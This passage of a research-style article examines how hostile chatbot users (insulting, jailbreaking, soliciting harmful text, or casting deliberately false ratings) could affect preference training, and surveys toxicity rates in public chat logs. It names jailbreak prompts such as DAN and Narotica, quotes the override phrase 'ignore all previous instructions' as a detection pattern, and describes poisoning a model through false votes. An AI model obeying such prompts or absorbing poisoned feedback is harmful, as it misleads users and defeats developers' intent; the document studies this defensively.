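# Hostile Users in Chat Logs and Their Effect on Preference Training

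## How user conversations train a chatbot, and what "hostile" means

A chatbot such as ChatGPT runs on a large language model, a program that predicts the next word of a text. A company then trains the model further to answer questions and hold a conversation. Much of this training relies on people's judgments of the model's answers. Companies pay some of these people, and the rest are ordinary users who press a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button, choose between two answers, or write back that an answer was wrong.

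Some users insult the chatbot, some try to trick it into breaking its rules, and some praise answers they know to be bad. Their conversations sit in the same logs as everyone else's, so a company that trains on its logs may train on them too. This worry became familiar with Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that went live on Twitter in March 2016 and was meant to learn from the people who wrote to it. Tay was soon posting racist and sexist messages, and Microsoft shut it down after 16 hours. Users got many of those posts by writing "repeat after me", so the case is weaker evidence about learning than its fame suggests. With present-day chatbots, a user's message has to go through several steps before it changes the model.

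### From a logged conversation to a changed model

The first stage of training, pretraining, only teaches a model to continue text. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the example of a strong pretrained model prompted with "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model gives the right name, then continues with text about internet gambling law and plant breeders' rights. Turning such a model into an assistant requires a second round of training. The standard method comes from *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), which introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT.

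OpenAI began with supervised fine-tuning. A team of about 40 contractors wrote good answers to about 13,000 prompts, and training made the model more likely to produce those answers word by word. Most of the prompts in the project came from customers who typed them into a test page on OpenAI's site. A hostile customer could therefore influence which prompts the model was trained on, but not what counted as a good answer.

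Next came the reward model, a second model that reads a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, the reward. The contractors ranked between four and nine answers to the same prompt, and each ranking broke down into pairs, a better answer and a worse one. To get from pairs to numbers, the usual tool is the Bradley-Terry formula, which statisticians also use to rate sports teams from their wins and losses:

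P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the rewards of the two answers. If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the gap is 1. Since sigmoid(1) is about 0.73, the formula predicts that about 73 raters in 100 would pick A. Scores of 12 and 11 would give the same prediction, since only the gap counts. Training works from the raters' choices back to the scores. If 73 of 100 comparisons favour A, the gap that fits them best is the logarithm of 73/27, which is again about 1. Few pairs appear in the training data more than once, so the reward model has to learn from features that many answers share. It does this by adjusting its scores to make the average of −log sigmoid(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) as small as possible.

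The formula does not account for who made a comparison or why, so a vote cast out of spite counts as much as a careful one. Honest votes are also noisy. Ouyang and colleagues found that their trained contractors agreed with one another only about 73% of the time.

In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the chatbot writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty with strength β keeps the chatbot close to its starting version, because the reward model is only reliable for answers like those it learned from. For InstructGPT, this stage used 31,000 customer prompts that no person had rated. If mistaken ratings taught the reward model to score a trait highly, it will also reward that trait in answers no rater saw.

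This procedure is slow and sometimes unstable. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) removes the need for a separate reward model. It starts from a known result. The chatbot that best balances reward against the penalty gives each answer its old probability multiplied by e^(reward/β), rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. Solving this equation for the reward gives each answer an implied reward, which is β times the logarithm of its new probability over its old one, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. The Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference in reward between two answers to the same prompt, so the extra term cancels. Direct preference optimization, or DPO, puts these implied rewards into the formula and trains the chatbot itself on the pairs. Pairs where the chatbot's current ranking disagrees with the rater's get the most weight,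 whether the chatbot or the rater is mistaken.

DPO still needs two answers to compare, but a user who clicks thumbs up or thumbs down has usually seen only one. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024) designed a method for this case in *KTO*. Each training example is a prompt, one answer and a mark of good or bad. The method compares the answer's implied reward with a reference point, which is roughly how far the chatbot has drifted from its starting version on average. It then pushes answers marked good above that point and answers marked bad below it. How hard it pushes follows a curve based on Kahneman and Tversky's work on how people weigh gains and losses, and the method is named after them. In tests on models of 1 to 30 billion parameters, KTO matched or beat DPO, and it still matched DPO with up to 90% fewer examples of good answers. It therefore suits thumbs data, where nobody controls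 the balance of praise and complaint.

All these methods are forms of preference training, which adjusts a model towards answers that people, or a model of their judgments, rate higher. It is now only one part of a chatbot's later training. Lambert lists it alongside supervised fine-tuning and a newer kind of reinforcement learning that rewards answers a computer can check, such as the solution to a mathematics problem. Users' opinions can do little damage when answers are checked this way, but they matter more for tone, helpfulness and what to refuse, where no such check exists.

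InstructGPT took its prompts from users and its ratings from contractors, but some later systems take both from users. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), an April 2025 update to ChatGPT added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as an extra reward signal because "a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong". Thumbs and votes are explicit feedback, which users give deliberately. Companies can also use implicit feedback, which they infer from what the user does next, such as correcting the answer, rephrasing the question, saying thanks or leaving.

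*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta trained the characters that people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The main reward came from paid annotators' comparisons. The team also trained small models to predict five user reactions, including a thumbs down and a written complaint, but in the end relied only on the predictions of a thumbs up and of whether the user would continue chatting within ten minutes. It used these only to help select answers for fine-tuning. The team reports that user signals stayed noisy even after extensive filtering. How much a bad-faith user can influence a chatbot therefore depends a good deal on how the company designs its training, and most companies publish much less about this than Meta.

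### Four kinds of hostile user

"Hostile" covers several kinds of conduct that can occur separately. Zeng, Hasan and He (2026) distinguish three of them in *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?*, all visible in the text of a conversation.

Directed hostility means insults or threats aimed at the assistant itself. For example, a user whose spreadsheet formula has failed twice might call the chatbot a pathetic heap of junk and say that someone should pull its plug.

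Coercive misuse is an attempt to force or trick the model into breaking its rules. It includes jailbreak prompts, which are texts written to disable a chatbot's restrictions, and false claims of authority. For example, a user might calmly claim to work on the chatbot's safety team and tell it to switch off its filters for a scheduled test.

Harmful-content solicitation is a request for sexual, violent or hateful text. The person asking may be polite to the assistant: "Could you please write me a funny poem about why people from the next valley are vermin? Thank you so much!"

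Zeng and colleagues searched the same conversations with both a list of hostile and coercive phrases and an automatic toxicity classifier, and the two methods mostly flagged different messages. The classifier flags the poem but misses the calm impostor. It also cannot distinguish abuse directed at the assistant from abuse that a user asked it to write.

The fourth kind is false ratings, which may leave no trace in the text of a conversation. A false rating is feedback that does not reflect the quality of the answer by the standard the developer wants the model to learn. For example, a user might ask for restaurant tips every evening and give a thumbs up whenever the answer names her brother's café, however bad the answer is otherwise. She is never rude and breaks no rule of the site. Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) trained models on such votes with both DPO and KTO. In *LLM Hypnosis*,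 they call such deliberate feedback "malicious but protocol-compliant".

Hostile words and false ratings therefore come apart in both directions:

| | The rating is correct | The rating is false |
|---|---|---|
| **Civil words** | A user thanks the chatbot for a working recipe and gives it a thumbs up. | A user thanks the chatbot for a made-up quotation, knows it is made up, and gives it a thumbs up. |
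| **Hostile words** | A user calls the chatbot an idiot for getting the date of a battle wrong and gives it a thumbs down. | A user curses the chatbot for declining to help him stalk someone and gives it a thumbs down. |

A company that deleted every rude conversation would lose the correction about the battle and keep the praise for the invented quotation. Ju, Xu and colleagues at Meta (2022) separated wording from labelling in an experiment. In *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*, they simulated "helpers" and "trolls" who labelled messages as safe or unsafe. Their standard troll writes the same ordinary language as a helper and differs only in its labels, 80% of which are wrong. Other versions mark everything as safe, or label carelessly without malice. Judging whether a message is safe is simpler than judging whether an answer is good, but in both tasks a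 person's wording and labelling can vary independently.

The would-be stalker in the bottom right cell of the table may be sincere, since the refusal really was useless to him. His rating is false only because the developer wants the model to refuse. If he had asked how to kill a frozen program, and the chatbot had refused because of the word "kill", the same curse and thumbs down would have been right. Mistaken refusals are common enough that Nie and colleagues had annotators check for them throughout the project. The standard can change even within one project. Ouyang and colleagues asked contractors to put helpfulness first when rating answers for training, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation, so a rating could be correct at one stage and false at the other.

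Honest feedback can also be false in this sense when it reflects a personal preference. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, collected complaints and corrections from real English conversations. In one example, a user asks for a pasta recipe and then objects that it should have been vegan. The request is fair, but a model shouldn't learn from it to give everyone vegan pasta. They had a language model judge whether each piece of feedback should apply to all users who ask the same question, and it said yes for only 47.9%. A human reviewer agreed with 86% of a sample of these judgments. So roughly half of this feedback, even if honest, could mislead a model if a company applied it to everyone.

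The complaints that passed were useful. When Don-Yehiya and colleagues showed a model the user's complaint and asked it to revise its answer, it fixed the problem in 89% of cases, compared with 70% without the complaint. A smaller model fixed 53% with the complaint and 26% without it. These figures are rough because an automatic judge decided what counted as fixed, and human checkers agreed with it only weakly on the real conversations. The study also did not sort complaints by tone. But an insult does not invalidate the correction that comes with it, which is a reason to be wary of treating angry users as bad raters.

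### What to count

The measured share of hostility in a log depends heavily on whether researchers count messages (which they usually call turns), conversations or users. In an invented example, a service has 100 users, who each hold ten conversations and write five messages in each. Four of them insult the chatbot in half of their conversations, with two insulting messages each time. In this log, 0.8% of messages are hostile, 2% of conversations contain hostility, and 4% of users are hostile.

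None of these percentages describes the ratings a reward model would learn from. Suppose the 100 users leave 50 ratings, and the four angry users, who have more to complain about, leave ten of them. Seven of those ten correctly reject bad answers and three are false. Two polite users each add one false rating. Hostile users have then supplied 20% of the ratings, but 10% of all ratings are false, and a search for insults would miss the polite users who left two of those five false ratings.

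Real logs rarely contain all the data needed for the whole calculation. Zeng and colleagues report that 4.96% of user turns and 6.82% of conversations triggered at least one of their detectors, but their data have no user identifiers, so it's unknown whether those messages came from many people or a few persistent ones.

Developers also change the mix of user data before they train on it. OpenAI capped InstructGPT's prompts at 200 per user, which limits how much any one user can contribute. Other steps increase a person's influence. For example, a contractor who ranks nine answers at once produces 36 comparisons. For preference training, the direct measure is the share of false ratings among the examples that remain after these steps, here called the overall share.

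The overall share doesn't show where the false ratings fall. If four of the five false ratings in the invented service concern refusals, and users rated only eight refusals in total, then half of the refusal ratings used to train the reward model are false, although the overall share is 10%. The local share is the fraction of false ratings among examples of one kind.

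## How often users are hostile in public chat logs

Companies rarely release their vast logs of user conversations, which *LMSYS-Chat-1M* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) attributes to competitive concerns. Public estimates therefore come mostly from researchers who ran a free chatbot website and released what visitors typed, or who collected conversations that users had posted online. Most of these researchers counted toxic text, which includes sexual, violent, hateful and rude messages, regardless of their target.

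### Toxic messages in WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M

WildChat gave people free access to ChatGPT's models through Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models and data, if they agreed to have their chats collected. The 2024 release has about a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. WildChat checked each user message with two automatic classifiers. Detoxify, an open model trained on online comments, scores rudeness, insults, threats and the like. OpenAI's moderation tool covers sexual content, harassment, hate, violence and self-harm. At least one of the two flagged 10.46% of user messages, and both flagged 3.73%.

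The classifiers often flagged different messages. *ShareChat* (Yan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) cites a rate of 6.05% for the moderation tool alone, which implies by subtraction that Detoxify flagged about 8.1%. So the moderation tool flagged less than half of the messages that Detoxify flagged, and Detoxify flagged less than two-thirds of those that the moderation tool flagged.

The moderation tool marked 88.51% of the turns it flagged as sexual. About 0.7% of all user turns were flagged only for something else, such as harassment or violence. WildChat's headline rate therefore reflects demand for erotica more than abuse of the chatbot.

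LMSYS-Chat-1M contains one million conversations from a free website that served 25 models between April and August 2023 and required no registration. Visitors could chat with one model, compare two side by side, or vote between two anonymous models in Chatbot Arena. Zheng and colleagues ran OpenAI's moderation tool on every message and counted a conversation as unsafe if the tool flagged any message in it. By this measure, 54,427 conversations (5.4%) were unsafe. The tool flagged 33,968 for sexual content, 21,167 for harassment, 9,499 for violence, 3,591 for hate and 863 for self-harm, and a conversation could fall under several categories.

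These figures include messages that the model wrote. If a user asks for a story with a cruel stepmother, the model's story can be flagged as harassment even though the user wrote nothing hostile. The terms can also mislead. In a separate comparison of models, Zheng and colleagues counted every conversation with a flagged user message as a jailbreak "attempt", although many such messages ask for something explicit without trying to get around the rules.

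WildChat also ran the moderation tool on the user turns of LMSYS-Chat-1M. According to Yan and colleagues, it flagged 3.08% of them, about half of WildChat's 6.05%. This is one of the few comparisons between corpora that use the same tool, unit and speaker, so the difference probably comes from what people used the two sites for.

### What human readers found

Zheng and colleagues expected the true amount of harmful content to be higher than their count, because they found many harmful conversations that the moderation tool had missed. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2023) measured the shortfall in *ToxicChat* by reading messages themselves. They took a random sample of opening messages, nearly all in English, that people typed into a demo of Vicuna, an early open chatbot, between 30 March and 12 April 2023. Much of LMSYS-Chat-1M later came from the same demo.

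Four researchers first labelled the same 720 messages. They agreed on 96% and found 7.22% toxic. To save work on the rest, they used an automatic scorer, Perspective, to set aside the messages that looked safest. On the trial batch, this would have missed one toxic message in 48. Two people read each of the other messages, and the group settled disagreements by discussion. Of the final 10,166 messages, 7.10% were toxic and 1.75% were jailbreaks. In a blog post, Lin and colleagues give slightly different figures for the released data, 7.18% and 1.78%, and report that people labelled 5,634 messages.

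The researchers defined toxicity broadly. One of their examples is a polite request to rank races by IQ. Their 7.10% is therefore mainly useful as a human count of jailbreaks and requests for harmful content combined, with no separate figure for insults to the chatbot.

OpenAI's moderation tool did badly on these messages. It was usually right when it flagged something, with a precision of 84.3%, but its recall was only 11.7%. It found only 10.5% of the jailbreaks, which often contain no toxic words. At those rates, it would flag about 1% of all messages, compared with the 7% the researchers counted. The shortfall in LMSYS-Chat-1M may be smaller, because OpenAI revised the tool during 2023 and the labels released with that corpus flag 4.03% of English opening messages.

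### An audit of hostility towards the assistant

Zeng and colleagues compared their phrase list and toxicity classifier on the English part of LMSYS-Chat-1M, which has 777,453 conversations and 1,498,473 user turns.

They wrote the phrase list themselves, as word patterns in eight categories. For example, an insult pattern matches "you are" followed by a word such as "useless", and a jailbreak pattern matches "ignore all previous instructions". Pasted stories and code can match these patterns by accident, so in messages longer than 800 characters, a match counted only if it fell in the first 400 characters or the last 200. This rule, which did not apply to jailbreak patterns, removed between a fifth and a quarter of the flags for profanity, insults, threats and sexual coercion.

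The moderation labels that come with the corpus served as the classifier. The word patterns were compared mainly with the labels for harassment and hate, the closest equivalent to hostility. The patterns flagged 31,755 turns and these two labels flagged 16,484, but only 3,240 turns were in both groups.

The two detectors gave the same verdict on 97.21% of turns, which sounds impressive until one considers that neither flags most messages. Two detectors that flagged turns at random, at these same rates, would agree on 96.83%. Cohen's kappa is a standard measure that corrects for this. It divides the agreement beyond chance by the largest amount possible:

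κ = (97.21 − 96.83) / (100 − 96.83) ≈ 0.12

A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. When the other moderation labels, including sexual content, are also counted, at least one detector flagged 4.96% of user turns. We can't learn much about hostility from that figure until we know how many of the flags are correct.

To check the flags, Zeng and colleagues sampled up to 80 flagged turns from each pattern category and had an AI model, Claude Opus 4.8, judge them. A flag counted as correct if the user, speaking in their own voice and to the assistant, did what the category describes. Flags on quotations, fiction, code and translation tasks counted as false alarms. The last column below is the share of turns flagged multiplied by the share of flags judged correct.

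| Category | User turns flagged | Precision | Estimated genuine share of user turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | 0.43% | 82.4% | 0.35% |
| Sexual coercion | 0.45% | 73.1% | 0.33% |
| Profanity | 0.79% | 11.5% | 0.09% |
| Demanding speech | 0.45% | 16.5% | 0.07% |
| Insults | 0.086% | 30.0% | 0.03% |
| Threats | 0.023% | 49.3% | 0.01% |
| Deceptive manipulation, such as false authority | 0.002% | 39.1% | below 0.001% |
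| Identity hate | 0.010% | 1.3% | below 0.001% |

Profanity produced the most flags, but nearly nine in ten were false alarms. Flags for demanding speech were also unreliable, partly because one of the patterns matches "yes or no", a phrase people also use when they ask a chatbot to classify something. Jailbreak phrases have few innocent uses, so jailbreaks became the most common category once the false alarms were removed.

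### From 3% of turns to 0.90%

Zeng and colleagues then estimated how many turns contained mistreatment of the assistant. They left out the moderation labels for sexual content, violence and self-harm, and kept the word patterns and the labels for harassment and hate. Together these flagged 44,999 turns, or 3.00%. The flagged turns fall into three groups, and precision has to be estimated separately for each.

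The patterns flagged 28,515 turns that the other detector did not (31,755 minus the 3,240 that both flagged). The precision for these turns is 39.5%, an average of the category figures in the table weighted by each category's number of flags.

Both detectors flagged 3,240 turns. The AI judge classified the content as aimed at the assistant in 35.0% of them. Most of the rest were erotica and role-play full of swearing.

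Only the moderation labels flagged the remaining 13,244 turns (16,484 minus 3,240). The judge classified 18 of the 223 it reviewed (8.1%) as aimed at the assistant. Most of the rest were requests for toxic content, including requests for racist jokes and a template that told the model to say something toxic as a member of some group.

The calculation is then:

- 28,515 × 0.395 ≈ 11,263
- 3,240 × 0.350 = 1,134
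- 13,244 × 0.081 ≈ 1,073
- total ≈ 13,470 turns
- 13,470 / 1,498,473 ≈ 0.90%

So about 30% of the flagged turns were genuine, or roughly nine user turns in every thousand.

### How far to trust the 0.90%

Zeng and colleagues give a 95% interval of 0.82% to 0.99% for the overall rate. The interval accounts for the small number of turns the judge labelled, but not for the judge's mistakes. The pattern-only group supplies 84% of the total, so the overall rate depends heavily on that group's precision. If the group's true precision were 30%, the overall rate would fall to 0.72%, and if it were 50%, the rate would rise to 1.10%.

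In a small check of the judge, one of the researchers relabelled 107 items without seeing its answers. Agreement ranged from 83% to 100% depending on the task. In six of the eight disagreements, the researcher accepted something the judge had rejected, so the judge may be a little strict. But the researcher took the first rows of each file, and the file of pattern matches was sorted by category, so every pattern match in the check was profanity. No human checked the matches for jailbreaks or sexual coercion, which make up about three quarters of the estimated genuine matches.

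The judge also read each message without the rest of the conversation, which can make it hard to tell a real threat from a line in a role-play that began earlier. The stored text stopped after 600 characters, and in 13.2% of the pattern samples the words that had triggered the flag came after that point. Excluding those samples raises the estimate slightly, to 0.94%.

A larger difficulty is that the judge did not apply the same test to all three groups. For turns that the moderation labels flagged, the test was whether the content was aimed at the assistant. For pattern matches, it was whether the user had really done what the category describes, and one category is pressing the chatbot for sexual content. This is why Zeng and colleagues call the total "mistreatment" rather than hostility. They say coercion and solicitation make up about half of the genuine pattern matches, but multiplying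 out the figures in the table gives a share closer to six in seven.

Directed hostility in the narrow sense is much rarer in the same data. Genuine profanity, insults and threats add up to about 0.13% of user turns, and the turns that only the moderation labels flagged add another 0.07%, for a total of roughly 0.2%, or one message in 500. The total is approximate because some turns match several categories and the 0.07% may include some coercion. It still suggests that most of the 0.90% consists of people trying to get something out of the model, and that plain abuse is a small part of it.

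Of the turns that the patterns flagged, 37.4% repeat an earlier flagged turn word for word. The 6,403 jailbreak flags come from 2,199 different texts. One version of the well-known "DAN" prompt, which tells the model to play an AI that can "do anything now", accounts for 191 of the flags. A company that removes duplicates from its training data would discard most of these jailbreak messages.

These checks cover only messages that a detector flagged. To look for missed cases, one of the researchers read 29 turns that neither detector had flagged and found mistreatment in four of them (13.8%, with a 95% interval of 5.5% to 30.6%). Across the roughly 1.42 million unflagged turns, a miss rate of 13.8% would mean nearly 200,000 missed cases, almost fifteen times the 13,470 in the main estimate. Based on the two ends of the interval, the broad rate of mistreatment could be anywhere from about 6%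 to 30% of user turns. Even this range understates the uncertainty, because the 29 turns came from one small part of the corpus.

All four missed cases were requests for harmful or explicit content or pressure within a role-play, so they mostly affect the broad rate. Finding no missed insults in 29 turns does not prove that they are rare, since a sample that small could easily contain none even if one turn in twenty were an insult. In a human count, Lin and colleagues found that 7.1% of opening messages on the same demo were toxic, which makes the lower end of the 6% to 30% range more believable than the upper end. They also found four times as many jailbreaks as the word patterns flagged, 1.75% against 0.43%. Part of that gap may exist because they counted only opening messages, where jailbreaks are most common.

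### Counts from newer logs

Most of these figures describe the first months of public chatbots. ShareChat, a more recent corpus from Yan and colleagues, contains 142,808 conversations that people made public through share links on ChatGPT, Perplexity, Grok, Gemini and Claude between April 2023 and October 2025. Yan and colleagues used the same two classifiers as WildChat, with the same threshold for Detoxify. Detoxify flagged 4.1% of user turns as toxic and the moderation tool flagged 2.9%, both about half of WildChat's rates.

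ShareChat's lower rate may reflect which conversations people choose to share, rather than users becoming more polite. They may well leave out chats that contain erotica or swearing. Yan and colleagues see a different bias in WildChat, whose users knew that researchers were collecting their chats and might have behaved better than usual. Even if they did, WildChat's rate was still higher than ShareChat's.

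*sharetrawl*, an extension of ShareChat, contains 244,484 shared conversations up to September 2026. A cheap AI model screens each conversation, and a stronger one scores those that look harmful. The stronger model flagged 6.15% of conversations. This rate is close to the older figures but not comparable with them, because about 84% of the flagged conversations are labelled "misinformation", which earlier counts did not include and which need not involve any hostility. Labels closer to hostile use are much rarer. The jailbreak label appears in 1,173 conversations (0.48%), and the main label for hate and harassment appears in 2,424 (0.99%). These labels describe whole conversations, so they can reflect the model's words as well as the user's, and no human has checked them.

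The newer version of WildChat has by far the highest number. According to *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026), WildChat's creators removed 1.54 million toxic conversations, about a third of the full collection, and left 3.20 million in the public version. Any measurement of hostility in the public version therefore leaves out the worst conversations.

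That third is a share of conversations, not of users. The same paper found that the remaining conversations repeat one another heavily. A filter for repeated seven-word sequences cut about a million English conversations to 247,830. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (Hicke and Tomlinson, 2026) traced huge spikes in the later part of the log to prompts built on identical templates for tasks such as translation. These prompts look more like software using the site than like people chatting. Neither paper shows whether such scripts also produced the toxic conversations, but a few heavy users with a script could produce a great many, and the count of conversations would not show it.

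Users disagree with chatbots far more often than they are hostile to them. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) covers almost 18,000 sessions in which software developers worked with AI coding agents. The developers corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported a failure in 45.7% of turns, and interrupted it in another 4.5%. These labels do not record tone, so some of the corrections may have been rude.

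### Why the estimates differ so widely

The table brings the main estimates together. The fourth column gives the definition behind each rate.

| Corpus | Date | Unit | What counts | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat | 2023–24 | User turns | Either of two classifiers flags the turn | 10.46% |
| WildChat | 2023–24 | User turns | Both classifiers flag the turn | 3.73% |
| LMSYS-Chat-1M, Zheng and colleagues | Apr–Aug 2023 | Conversations | Moderation tool flags any message, by user or model | 5.4% |
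| ToxicChat, Lin and colleagues | Mar–Apr 2023 | Opening messages | Researchers judge the message toxic | 7.10% |
| ToxicChat, Lin and colleagues | Mar–Apr 2023 | Opening messages | Researchers judge the message a jailbreak | 1.75% |
| LMSYS-Chat-1M in English, Zeng and colleagues | Apr–Aug 2023 | User turns | Word patterns or any moderation label | 4.96% |
| LMSYS-Chat-1M in English, Zeng and colleagues | Apr–Aug 2023 | User turns | Mistreatment of the assistant, corrected for false alarms | 0.90% |
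| LMSYS-Chat-1M in English, calculated from Zeng and colleagues | Apr–Aug 2023 | User turns | Abuse aimed at the assistant, corrected for false alarms | about 0.2% |
| ShareChat, Yan and colleagues | Apr 2023–Oct 2025 | User turns | Detoxify; moderation tool | 4.1%; 2.9% |
| ShareChat, Yan and colleagues | Apr 2023–Oct 2025 | Conversations | Any toxic user turn, by Detoxify; by moderation tool | 9.7%; 6.8% |
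| *sharetrawl* | Up to Sept 2026 | Conversations | AI judge finds any of many harms, including misinformation | 6.15% |
| *sharetrawl* | Up to Sept 2026 | Conversations | AI judge labels the conversation a jailbreak | 0.48% |
| WildChat-4.8M, full collection | 2023–25 | Conversations | Removed by its creators as toxic | about 32% |

Much of the variation in the rates comes from differing definitions. The three rates for the English part of LMSYS-Chat-1M cover the same messages, yet the highest is about 25 times the lowest. The highest rate includes requests for sexual content and all the false alarms, which the lowest excludes.

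The measured rate of harmful text depends on the detector and its cut-off. In *sharetrawl*, two classifiers scored the same 1,985,426 user and model turns. Detoxify flagged 1.69% of them, and Llama Guard, a safety classifier from Meta, flagged 4.80%. Detoxify gives each message a score between 0 and 1. *sharetrawl* counts a turn as toxic at 0.5 or above, whereas WildChat and ShareChat used 0.1, so a mildly rude message can count as toxic in one corpus but not in another.

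The measured rate of toxicity depends on whether one counts turns or conversations. In ShareChat, Detoxify flagged 4.1% of user turns, but 9.7% of conversations contained at least one flagged user turn. Longer conversations have more chances to contain one, so the rate by conversation will tend to rise as people hold longer conversations, even if their individual messages are no ruder.

Moderation scores also differ by language. *An bhfuil Gaeilge agat?* (Creo, 2024) compared them for 28 European languages in WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M, using each message's highest category score on a scale from 0 to 1. The average user message scored about 0.05 in English, 0.02 in Spanish and 0.006 in Ukrainian. People who write to chatbots in Ukrainian may be more polite, or the moderation tool may be worse at recognising abuse in Ukrainian. Either way, a rate from English messages would be a poor estimate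 for a service with users around the world.

The remaining difference is who uses these sites, and for what. Zeng and colleagues warn against applying their rates to ordinary chatbot services, because many visitors to Chatbot Arena came to test the models, often with jailbreaks and explicit requests. WildChat's users are also unusual: Hicke and Tomlinson compared them with users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot in 2024 and found that they most resembled Copilot's heaviest users. By the end of the period studied, 55.3% of WildChat conversations asked the model to write something, compared with 11.6% on Copilot, where almost half were simple factual questions. A service that people mostly use to look things up probably receives fewer requests for erotic stories, since those are writing requests. It may not receive fewer insults, because wrong answers to simple questions can annoy people too. Hicke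 and Tomlinson did not measure toxicity, so their comparison does not show how often Copilot's users swear at it.

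## Which users, models and services the hostility comes from

A low rate of hostile messages can come from many people who each lose their temper once, or from a few people who are hostile in most of their messages. A company that caps how much any one user contributes to its training data would remove much of the hostility in the second case but little in the first. Researchers need to know who wrote each message to tell the two cases apart, and public logs record this poorly.

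### From a share of messages to a share of people

A simple identity connects the two shares:

share of turns that are hostile = share of users who are hostile × (hostile turns per hostile user ÷ turns per average user)

Suppose 1% of users are hostile. If each sends as many hostile messages as the average user sends messages of any kind, 1% of turns are hostile. If each sends five times as many, 5% are. If most of them swear once in a long and otherwise ordinary history, the share of hostile turns falls well below 1%.

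*WildChat* (Zhao, Ren and colleagues, 2024) provides data for a rough version of this calculation for jailbreaks. Many of the jailbreak prompts in its log were exact copies of texts circulating online. For each of the seven most prominent, the paper reports the number of uses, the number of internet (IP) addresses that sent it, and how often a toxicity classifier flagged the chatbot's reply. The fourth column below divides uses by addresses.

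| Copied prompt | Uses | Addresses | Uses per address | Replies flagged as toxic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narotica | 3,903 | 211 | 18.5 | 62% |
| Do Anything Now | 2,337 | 531 | 4.4 | 16% |
| NsfwGPT | 1,684 | 294 | 5.7 | 68% |
| EroticaChan | 883 | 88 | 10.0 | 66% |
| 4chan user | 408 | 56 | 7.3 | 61% |
| Alphabreak | 356 | 72 | 4.9 | 38% |
| JailMommy | 274 | 45 | 6.1 | 71% |

Of the jailbreak prompts in WildChat, Narotica was used the most times, but Do Anything Now was used by two and a half times as many addresses. Addresses that used Narotica pasted it more times, on average, than the average WildChat address sent messages of any kind (about 13).

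Together the seven prompts account for 9,845 uses from at most 1,297 addresses, about 0.6% of the 204,736 addresses in the corpus. If each use is one turn, the identity gives 0.63% × (7.6 ÷ 12.9) ≈ 0.37% of user turns. Zhao and colleagues do not report how the uses are distributed across addresses. Narotica's 3,903 uses could come from 211 people who each pasted it 18 or 19 times, or from one script that sent thousands and 210 people who each tried it once.

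People may reuse a jailbreak prompt more often when it works. The two prompts that worked least often, Do Anything Now and Alphabreak, also have the fewest uses per address. Seven prompts are too few to establish this, and counting flagged replies is a crude measure of success, since a jailbreak that obtained lock-picking instructions would count as a failure. But if people do keep using what works, a permissive model will receive more jailbreak messages than a strict one from the same number of people.

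An IP address also doesn't reliably identify one person. WildChat required no account, and Zhao and colleagues noticed that some users' addresses changed in the middle of a conversation. Someone whose address keeps changing counts as several light users, which makes hostility look more evenly spread than it is. People who share an address at a school or office count as one user, which makes hostility look more concentrated. The release includes scrambled addresses and browser details, which rarely change on a given device, so researchers could use both to link some conversations more reliably. Zhao and colleagues did not do this.

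LMSYS-Chat-1M doesn't allow even that. Zheng and colleagues counted 210,479 addresses while collecting it, but the released records carry no user identifier.

A heavy user can sometimes be recognized from the text of the chats. Ensign, Sleight and Fish (2025), in *The LLM Has Left The Chat*, examined 8,319 WildChat conversations that a small open model left when given the option. They set aside 728 conversations about fish dying from farts, which they thought were "probably from a single user". One person may therefore have produced almost 9% of what looked like a broad sample of unpleasant chats.

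### Whole histories from Microsoft's Zo

Chat histories from Zo, an older chatbot, give a better view of individual users. Microsoft released Zo in late 2016, after shutting down Tay. Zo found most of its replies by searching a large index of scraped conversations, and it did not use a large language model. *Learning from a Generative AI Predecessor* (Brinkman and Grudin, 2024) analysed the complete chat histories of 2,000 users. At least three judges read each history and chose the user's main motive, and they reached agreement for 93.4% of users.

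Excluding the quarter or so who barely tried Zo, about 16% of the sampled users were trolls, who typically wanted to trick it into saying something offensive and post the result online. Another 4% came mainly to abuse it. A table in the same paper gives 10.1% for abuse, but its shares add up to 105%. With 4% they add up to about 99%, so the lower figure is probably right. Neither percentage describes Zo's whole audience, because Brinkman and Grudin balanced their sample across four messaging platforms and different levels of activity.

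Abusive users averaged 46 exchanges in total with Zo, compared with 60 for people who came to chat and 127 for people who wanted companionship. But a few abusive users, whom Brinkman and Grudin call "super-manipulators", were among the most engaged users in the study. They tried to break Zo down and control it, often returning daily. They built complicated storylines and remarked on small changes after software updates. A company that looked only at the average abusive user would miss the few who contribute a great deal to its logs.

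### Who comes to which model

In LMSYS-Chat-1M, hostility differs greatly between models. Zeng and colleagues compared the 24 models with at least 2,000 English conversations by the share of conversations in which the moderation labels flagged a user message for harassment or hate. That share ranged from 0.54% for an early version of Claude to 7.21% for fastchat-t5-3b, a small open model.

One explanation is provocation, where weak models make people angry by giving bad answers. The other is selection, where people who were going to write such messages anyway choose certain models. Zeng and colleagues separated the two by looking at when the flagged message came, since a user's first message can't be a reaction to the model's answers.

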